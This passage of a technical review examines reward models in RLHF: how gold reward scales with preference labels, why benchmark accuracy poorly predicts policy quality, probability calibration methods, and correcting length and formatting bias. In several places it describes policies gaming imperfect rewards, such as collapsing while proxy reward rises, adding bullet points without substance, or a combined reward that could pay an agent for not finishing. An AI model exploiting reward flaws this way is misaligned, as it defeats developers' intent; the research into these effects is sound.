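Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on growing portions of this dataset, starting at 600 comparisons.

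They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold reward across values of N up to 8,192. They also tried reweighting, which weights each sampled response in proportion to e raised to a multiple of its proxy reward. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M), with four choices of f, to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for, in seven of the ten settings.

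| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
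| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Exact labels always mark the response with the higher gold reward as the winner. For the noisy labels, the researchers drew each winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether √log M fits better than log M. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish the curves for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight-line function of log M between 600 and 300,000 labels.

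The labels were simulated, and even the noisy ones contained only random errors, so the curve doesn't measure the effect of biases that human labellers share. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. Best-of-N and reweighting both select from responses the starting policy already produces, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and can fail in other ways.

The experiment also used the gold reward to choose the best N for each proxy. A developer can't do that, and would need trusted human judgements to find a good stopping point. In ordinary practice, developers would probably gain less from the same labels.

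Datasets with more labels also covered more prompts and gave the reward model more training updates, and either could explain some of the rise. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Training made a single pass in batches of 600, so the reward model received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes didn't replace new labels, which makes training length a less likely explanation, but they tested this only at a few thousand comparisons.

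The curve fitted well even though the normal distribution in the theory is only an approximation. The gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely.

### What doubling the labels is worth

If we ignore the fitted intercept a for now, we can treat the gain as proportional to √log M. Doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raises √log M from 3.03 to 3.15, or about 3.7%. Doubling them from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it from 3.39 to 3.49, or about 3.0%.

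The intercept can change these percentages a lot. For example, if the fitted gain were zero at 600 labels, the same two doublings would increase it by 22% and 12%.

Comparing the two doublings with each other avoids this problem. Whatever the intercept, doubling from 100,000 labels adds about 90% as much gold reward as doubling from 10,000. It takes ten times as many new labels, so each new label adds about one eleventh as much. If log M is the right curve, the two doublings add the same amount, and each new label in the larger one adds one tenth as much. A developer deciding whether to buy this many labels would make much the same decision with either curve.

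### Gains from reinforcement learning

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with up to 200 billion parameters, mostly for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They trained their reward models on a mixture of preference labels and labels for whether an answer was correct.

More data made the reward models better at best-of-N selection. On a set of 11,000 mathematics questions, Hou and colleagues compared adding questions with adding solutions to the same questions. For a given dataset size, more questions always gave a better reward model. This suggests that Aouad and colleagues, who used 300 comparisons per prompt, may understate how much the same number of labels could help if spread over more prompts.

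Reinforcement learning improved scores much less than best-of-N did with the same reward models. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. With four sampled responses per prompt, it reached 52.3 using a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 using a 32-billion-parameter one. With sixteen responses per prompt, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6, so the larger reward model's advantage fell from 1.2 points to 0.6. On a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

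They also trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The proxy reward kept rising, but benchmark scores improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. In Gao and colleagues' earlier, smaller-scale experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy likewise gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although both peaked at almost the same KL.

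Hou and colleagues' results show that the last stage of RLHF can lose much of a reward model's improvement. They don't give a policy gain per label, because the study didn't train policies with reward models built from different numbers of labels. Hou and colleagues think inaccurate reward models may be what limits reinforcement learning. If so, more accurate reward models should produce better policies, and researchers have tested this directly.

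### Accuracy and best-of-N

For best-of-N, a more accurate reward model usually gives better results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark that mostly asks them to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Each model then chose among 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark score and best-of-16 performance correlated at 0.87. This makes sense because best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one.

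The 113 models varied widely in quality, though, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation doesn't show that the gain of one or two points that another doubling of labels might bring would reliably improve the chosen responses.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

The relationship is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data. A developer whose reward model is already in that range could double the number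 of labels several more times and see no difference in the policy.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did worse than this. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family or version than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

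Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely when they score above the policy's average and less likely when they score below it. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, the policy changes slowly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the policy samples for a given prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can still give responses nearly equal scores and train the policy very slowly.

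Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance after this step if it gives almost equal scores to the responses the policy usually generates and spreads its scores widely over responses the policy rarely generates.

The idea was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model supplying the gold reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth was made by compressing the differences between gold rewards without changing their order.

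| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on public responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward improved the policy more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. With longer training, the gains from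 the proxies levelled off sooner, and the proxies sometimes began to make the policy worse, so accuracy still matters.

The negative correlation with accuracy is largely due to the artificial, perfectly accurate reward model. In Razin and colleagues' measurements, the five proxies trained in the normal way rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so they can't show which of the two matters more. In these proxies, training on labels for the policy's own responses instead of public ones lowered accuracy on public responses by 13 points and raised it on the policy's by 7. A developer who checked only the public benchmark would have been misled into thinking that labels on the policy's own responses had made the reward model worse.

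The best reward model also depends on the policy, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained several policies with four public reward models. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but this did not carry over to the gold reward.

### Which errors affect the policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines which reward model errors do harm and shows that many have little effect. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes hardly changes training. A wrong score that is below the policy's average usually doesn't matter either, because training makes that response less likely anyway. The exception is when the response was the best one available.

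A reward model's mistake can even help the policy improve. In the paper's simplest model, the push towards a response is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The policy's average is then about −0.82, and the push towards the mediocre response is about 90 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one. The policy can settle on the mediocre response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would send the policy straight to the excellent one.

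Shang and colleagues used this to improve the accuracy measure by not counting a ranking mistake if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but every version had a correlation below 0.4, and some were negative. The gold reward again came from another reward model, though they found similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies.

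A reward model can also choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. Two of them had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%). The policy trained with one kept improving, while the other policy's performance collapsed even as its reward rose. On the first benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. It might, for example, prefer a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, and a policy can then learn during training to add the bullet points without the sympathy.

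Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while the share of choices that were correct for sound reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. They tested only a handful of reward models, several of which they had trained themselves, and the models' accuracies were so similar that a strong correlation with accuracy was unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

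One of their comparisons resembles the choice a developer faces when buying more labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model further on preference data, rewarding it only for choosing the right response. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. The half-point drop could be chance, but the 6.5-point gain in accuracy brought no visible benefit. When they also required sound reasons for the choice, accuracy was almost the same, at 89.8%, and the policy's average rose to 59.7.

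Better benchmarks may make a reward model's accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have. Until a measure like this proves reliable across different policies, a developer who wants to know how many labels would match the benefit of a correction has to train or select with both reward models and compare the resulting responses.

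## Rescaling predicted preference probabilities

Probability calibration costs far less than collecting the labels discussed so far, because a developer can fit a correction in seconds on a few hundred held-out labels. But the usual corrections don't change how the model ranks responses, so they help only systems that use the size of the scores as well as their order.

### Four ways to fit a correction

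All four methods need labelled pairs that were not used to train the reward model. The developer calculates each pair's margin, the difference between its two scores, and compares the margins with the labels.

Temperature scaling divides every margin by a single number T. The developer picks the T that minimises the average of

−log sigmoid((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T)

over the held-out pairs. A T above 1 pulls the predictions towards one half. A margin of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88 as it stands and 0.73 at T = 2, with the same winner. If people agree with the reward model on 73% of pairs with that margin, then T = 2 is the right correction.

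A few hundred labels are enough to fit T, which is a single number. Suppose every margin is 2 and the true rate of agreement is 73%. With 500 labels, the observed rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, which puts T roughly between 1.8 and 2.2.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in sigmoid(a × margin + b). For preference pairs, b should be zero, because otherwise the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A don't add up to 1. Platt scaling is then the same as temperature scaling with a = 1/T. A nonzero b is useful when a model judges single responses, for example by predicting whether a piece of code works, because those predictions can all be too high.

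Histogram binning sorts the held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. With five bins of 100 pairs, in order of increasing margin, the higher-scoring response might win 52%, 61%, 58%, 74% and 83% of the time. A pair in the third bin would then get a lower probability than one in the second, even though its margin is larger. The dip is probably noise, because each frequency has a standard error of up to five points. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 600 labels per bin, or 3,000 in total.

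Isotonic regression avoids such dips by finding the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall as the margin rises. It goes through the pairs in order of margin and averages neighbouring groups wherever the frequency drops, until no drops remain. In the example, it would merge the second and third bins at 59.5%. The developer doesn't have to choose bins in advance, but a curve this flexible can still fit noise when there are few labels.

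### Why the ranking stays the same

Let g be any strictly increasing function, so that g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y. If the developer replaces every score r with g(r), the chosen response outscores the rejected one in exactly the same pairs as before, so pairwise accuracy does not change. The highest of N scores also remains the highest, so best-of-N picks the same response. This holds however badly calibrated the model was and however many labels were used to fit g. More preference labels can correct a wrong ranking, which no strictly increasing rescaling can do.

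If the developer applies g to the margins instead, equal scores must also still give a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling meets this condition. Binning and isotonic regression are not strictly increasing, so they can produce ties, and binning can reverse the order of two predictions. A developer who uses either should keep the original scores for picking winners. (Bias correction, by contrast, can change rankings.)

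### One temperature and the KL coefficient

Reinforcement learning does use the size of the rewards, so a temperature could matter there. Write λ for the coefficient on the KL penalty, which is the 1/β of the training objective given earlier. With all rewards divided by T, the objective becomes

average reward / T − λ × KL = (1/T) × (average reward − λT × KL).

The factor 1/T in front doesn't affect which policy scores highest, so dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by T.

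The formula for the ideal policy gives the same result. *RewardUQ* states that this policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/λ). If only two responses are available, both equally likely at first and with rewards 2 apart, the ideal policy picks the one with the higher reward 88% of the time at λ = 1. Dividing the rewards by 2 lowers this to 73%, and so does raising λ to 2.

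Developers already tune λ. *RewardUQ* tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training policies directly on preference pairs, a range that easily covers a factor of 2. Some algorithms also rescale the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread before every update, which cancels out a global temperature completely. The factor 1/T does make the gradients smaller, which may call for a different learning rate, but developers already set that too.

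### Where the size of a score matters

The equivalence with λ holds only when a single number rescales all the rewards. A non-linear rescaling can change what the policy learns, even if it is strictly increasing. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1, and another scores 0 or 2.4 with equal chance. The riskier way has the higher average raw score, 1.2. If the developer instead uses the probability of beating a reference answer with a score of 0, the steady way averages 0.73 and the risky one 0.71. Training then favours the steady way, even though the ranking of individual responses is unchanged.

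Scale also matters when a developer adds several rewards together, and fitting a temperature to one of the reward models can then change even a best-of-N choice. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 1 and 1.5. A wins by 3 to 2.5. If the helpfulness model turns out to be overconfident and the developer halves its scores with a temperature of 2, B wins by 2 to 1.5.

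Some training rules weight each pair by the probability the model gives the rejected response, so that training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. A pair with a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response has a weight of 0.12, and a tied pair has a weight of 0.5. At T = 2, the first weight rises to 0.27 and the second stays at 0.5, so the easy pair counts for more than twice as much relative to the tied one.

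Thresholds are probably the most familiar case. A developer might use the reward model's label whenever its predicted probability is at least 0.8 and ask a person otherwise. Without a correction, the developer would accept the model's label at any margin of at least 1.39. If the right temperature is 2, the model is correct only 67% of the time at that margin, and the cutoff should be 2.77. The developer could also find the cutoff by checking raw margins against labels, but this amounts to calibrating the model at a single point and also needs held-out labels.

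### Sampling budgets

A calibrated probability can also help decide how many responses to generate. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied this with process reward models, which score a partly finished solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have at least one success with probability C, the system needs

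N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 0.99, this means 2 attempts when p is 0.9 and 21 when p is 0.2. A model that predicts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.2 would stop after 2 attempts, which contain a correct answer only 36% of the time.

The process reward models that Park and colleagues tested were overconfident, especially about weak language models and hard problems. To correct this, they took 500 questions from a mathematics training set, had each language model finish many partial solutions repeatedly, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They then replaced the reward model's final layer with one that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of this success rate. For the 10th percentile, the training loss penalises overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, which makes the prediction cautious. The labels came from checking final answers automatically,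 without human judgement.

On a test set similar to the calibration questions, ECE across six language models was 0.10–0.28 before the correction and 0.09–0.15 after it. On problems from the AIME, a much harder competition, it fell from 0.24–0.51 to 0.004–0.10. The 0.004 belongs to a model that solves only 0.4% of the problems, so predicting almost certain failure every time is enough to make it well calibrated.

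The system could then choose its own budget, up to 64 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the easier test set.

| Language model | One answer | Always 64 answers | Adaptive, uncalibrated | Adaptive, calibrated | Share of the 64 answers used when calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
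| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

The uncalibrated model was so confident that it almost always stopped after one answer, which removed the benefit of sampling. With calibration, the system kept most of that benefit while generating far fewer answers than the full budget allowed. It generated about four times as many answers for the hardest questions as for the easiest. On the AIME problems it saved little, using 91–100% of the full budget.

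Park and colleagues used the calibrated model only to set the number of answers, and used the original model to choose among them. The whole gain therefore came from the predicted probabilities rather than from better ranking. The method saves computation, which a developer can't easily convert into a number of preference labels.

### Calibration in reinforcement learning

If miscalibrated rewards damage reinforcement learning, calibration could be worth much more than these savings. The most striking evidence comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models for coding agents that fix bugs in real software over many steps. The reward model reads a record of the agent's work and predicts the probability that the fix is correct. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When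 they were used as rewards, training improved smoothly with version A but became unstable and eventually collapsed with version B.

Version A's ECE was about a third of version B's, but A was also better at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Shum and colleagues found that A's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.095 higher than B's. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling B's scores with an increasing function could have repaired its ECE but would have left the AUC gap unchanged. To find out how much of the collapse was due to calibration, someone would have to rescale B's scores and repeat the training.

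The same problem affects their later comparison of four rewards for training an agent. The figures are percentages of tasks solved on four benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Software tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
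| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model did far worse than the good one, but it had a lower AUC as well.

The scale clearly matters for the combined reward in the top row. This reward is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the fix passes the tests or minus 0.5 if the agent never finishes. If the fix fails the tests, the score is unchanged. An unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 gets 0.4, more than a finished but failed attempt with a score of 0.3. Overconfident scores could therefore reward the agent for not finishing.

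*SWE-RM* also shows that calibration can worsen greatly with little effect on selection. It compares reward models trained on equally large datasets with different ratios of successes to failures. With two successes per failure, ECE was 0.121, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts solved 71.0% of tasks. With eight failures per success, ECE was 0.541, and the same method solved 70.6%. A model trained mostly on failures tends to predict too low a probability of success. Much of that error is probably a constant shift, which the b in Platt scaling could remove with a few hundred labels.

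Extra training data also improved calibration. A reward model trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. But best-of-N results had mostly stopped improving by 25,000 examples. If a developer bought the remaining 75,000 only to get better probabilities, rescaling might well have achieved that at a tiny fraction of the cost. The larger dataset also separated successes from failures more clearly, which rescaling would not have done.

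### How well calibrated current reward models are

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each question, they converted the scores of the four responses into probabilities of being the best one, then compared these with how often each response was correct. Models with a low ECE tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong, so the model's confidence is a less reliable sign of correctness.

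The ECE measurement may be flawed. The formula printed in the paper divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores. Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score should leave the probabilities unchanged, which requires exponentiating the scores before dividing. If the evaluation used the formula as printed, the differences in ECE would be partly arbitrary.

Even with the right formula, a reward model's ECE on a benchmark depends on the labels. RewardBench 2 has one correct answer per question, while human labellers often disagree about which answer is better. A reward model that matches its labellers' 75% agreement will therefore look underconfident on a benchmark where the better answer is always labelled correct. Fitting a temperature on the benchmark would fix this without changing accuracy, so the correlation between ECE and accuracy depends partly on how developers scale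 their models' rewards.

Better calibration can even come with worse ranking. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The researchers also trained a version on labels of good, normal or bad, so that it would put most of the probability in the matching third of the scale. This roughly halved its ECE, from 10.62% to 5.18%. But pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, while the average on three other benchmarks rose slightly, from 68.5% to 68.9%. (The 90.90% accuracy given earlier for this version is probably for choosing the right grade.) Unlike rescaling, this method adds new information about quality during training, so it needs extra labels. An AI model supplied most of them here, with some manual correction.

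*RewardUQ* instead examines the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. A reward model might predict 60% because people are divided, or because its training data contained nothing similar. To distinguish these cases, the paper compares four ways of putting an interval around each score, including sets of 20 small scoring networks and a Bayesian calculation on the final layer. No method was consistently best, and starting from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs generally mattered more than the choice of method.

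ECE was usually below 0.10 for all four methods. But the researchers had first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so calibration seems to have got somewhat worse on the new benchmark in some cases. They did not test any of the methods in reinforcement learning.

Unlike rescaling, intervals around reward scores can change a best-of-N choice. Suppose response A scores 2.0 ± 1.5 and response B scores 1.6 ± 0.3. A cautious system that compares the lower ends, 0.5 and 1.3, picks B, although A has the higher score. Developers can also use the intervals to choose which comparisons to label next.

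### When the policy changes

A developer fits a rescaling to the responses available at the time, and training then changes the policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two for process reward models. Let q₁ be the true success rate of the language model that produced the training labels, and q₂ that of the model now in use. Then

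prediction − q₂ = (prediction − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.80, but the old model succeeds 75% of the time and the new one 40%. Perfect calibration against the old model lowers the prediction to 0.75, which is still 0.35 too high for the new model. When Qiao and colleagues had a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finish the solutions, the predictions were too high on average, more so on unfamiliar problems. In reinforcement learning, the policy should get better at the task, so the predictions could also be too low.

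Their own correction trains several scoring networks, gives more weight to those that best predict held-out results, and then shifts weight towards the lower predictions. Average ECE on four benchmarks fell from 0.257 to 0.186, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. A single increasing function could not have raised accuracy, because it would have preserved the ranking. This method can change the ranking because its weights differ from one partial solution to the next. The benchmark tests used the same 8-billion-parameter model to write and finish all the solutions, so they don't show how well the correction would work during training.

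Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in simple rescaling. They also fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These methods worked quite well when a model was overconfident about nearly everything, as the smallest Llama was, but typically failed on the harder AIME problems. They apply the same curve to every question, while the retrained final layer can take the question into account.

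For preference reward models, the second error term disappears, because how often people prefer A to B depends on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them. The mix of pairs still changes, because an improving policy produces more of the hard-to-rank pairs of good responses that Bai and colleagues described. A developer might fit T = 1.2 at the start and later need T = 2. The old correction would then turn a margin of 2 into a probability of 0.84 when the correct value is 0.73. By the equivalence above, a rising T also suggests that the KL penalty should become stronger.

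The only way to notice such a drift is to label fresh pairs from the current policy and refit T. About 500 labels per check should be enough. By the dialogue formula, adding those 500 labels to a training set of 80,000 would raise accuracy by less than 0.01 points, so they are more useful for the check if the system uses the probabilities.

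## Removing length and format bias from reward scores

Unlike rescaling, bias correction can change which response ranks first, so it can improve best-of-N. It usually targets length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response is the chosen one 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains RLHF had made with ordinary reward models.

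### Estimating the bias from the scores

The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per character. A common setting is 0.001, so an extra thousand characters lowers the score by one point. The same penalty can overwhelm one reward model's scores and barely affect another's, because the models score on different scales. Among the five that Fein and colleagues tested, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.005 to 20 points.

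Huang and colleagues instead estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that

score = quality + bias(length),

and that quality doesn't depend on length across a large, varied set of responses. If that holds, which is not guaranteed, the average score at each length shows the bias at that length, up to a constant. The bias must also change slowly with length, and there must be enough responses of every length to average.

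Suppose response A scores 3.0 and response B scores 2.6, so A wins by 0.4. Responses of about A's length score 2.2 on average, and those of about B's length score 1.5, so length gives A a 0.7-point advantage. Subtracting that from A's margin gives 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so B wins after the correction.

The method has two versions, neither of which uses preference labels. Local averaging takes the mean score of all responses within a set number of characters of a given length. A narrow window gives noisy averages, while a wide one mixes lengths with different biases. Locally weighted regression is less sensitive to the choice of window width. For each length, it fits a straight line to the responses nearest in length (a third of the data by default), gives closer responses more weight, and uses the line's value at that length. It then refits the resulting curve several times, giving less weight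 to responses whose scores lie far from it.

### Gains on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 Bradley–Terry reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. Regression alone raised the average score by 2.93 points, and a length penalty followed by regression raised it by 3.11. Five models got worse with regression alone and four with both steps, by about one point at most. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward score fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

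Applying the same regression to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of length gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. The researchers suggest that the two features overlap, and that their method wrongly gives both equal weight when it identifies similar responses.

The gain would probably be less than three points in practice, because the researchers fitted each curve to the same 5,970 RewardBench responses they tested it on. They used no labels, so the correct answers didn't influence the curve, but it was fitted to the prompts and lengths in the test. A developer would have to fit the curve on one set of responses and use it on others. In another experiment, a few hundred responses gave most of the gain, though the researchers again seem to have used the same responses for the fit and the test.

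RewardBench also favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy on the whole benchmark and 90% on its hardest chat questions, so a reward model can improve its score just by rewarding length less. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which replaces the bias towards long responses with one towards short responses.

Models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.47 on the whole benchmark and 0.76 on the hardest chat questions. The average gain across 33 models from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the gain for a newer model that has already lost most of this preference.

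### Policies trained on corrected scores

To test whether the correction improves a policy, Huang and colleagues took 60,000 prompts with five responses each from the policy. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They then measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares the policy's responses with a reference model's and a regression adjusts the result for differences in length.

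| Policy | Reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Average characters, original | Average characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Gains of 7 to 10 points are large, but the metric and the correction both rest on the assumption that extra length deserves no credit. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, repeated the experiment and also reported the ordinary win rate. With FsfairX, the length-controlled win rate rose by 5.3 points for both policies, but the ordinary win rate fell by 2.7 points for Llama and 7.2 for Gemma. The GPT-4 judge favors long answers,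 so this fall doesn't prove that the responses got worse. Still, ratings on MT-Bench, which also uses a GPT model as judge, fell slightly in three of the paper's four settings.

A plain length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate more than regression did in all four of these settings, but in three of them it also lowered the ordinary win rate more. With one reward model, the penalty made Gemma's responses shorter than they had been before training.

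Results are more reassuring on tests that don't reward length. In one of Huang and colleagues' settings, training on uncorrected scores lowered Gemma's average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following from 63.7 to 55.3. Both correcting for length and using a length penalty reduced this drop.

### Pooled data and single prompts

A curve fitted across many prompts can give the wrong correction for responses to a single prompt. Suppose a reward model gives essays an average score of 3 and short factual answers an average of 1, but its scores don't depend on length among responses to the same prompt. Essays average 500 words and factual answers 50. In the pooled data, scores rise by 2 points over 450 words. Subtracting this trend lowers the score of a 600-word essay by 0.44 points more than that of a 500-word essay answering the same prompt, so the corrected scores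 favor shorter responses. Bradley–Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't constrain how average scores differ between prompts.

Fein and colleagues found this problem when they tested the regression on best-of-64. They fitted it on responses to 293 AlpacaEval prompts and applied it to 512 others. In the pooled data, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the corrected scores from four of the five reward models tended to be higher for shorter responses. Responses selected with the corrected scores had an average length-controlled win rate of 49.7% against those selected with the uncorrected scores, so they were no better. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths questions, the correction lowered the average accuracy of the selected answers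 from 62.1% to 61.2%.

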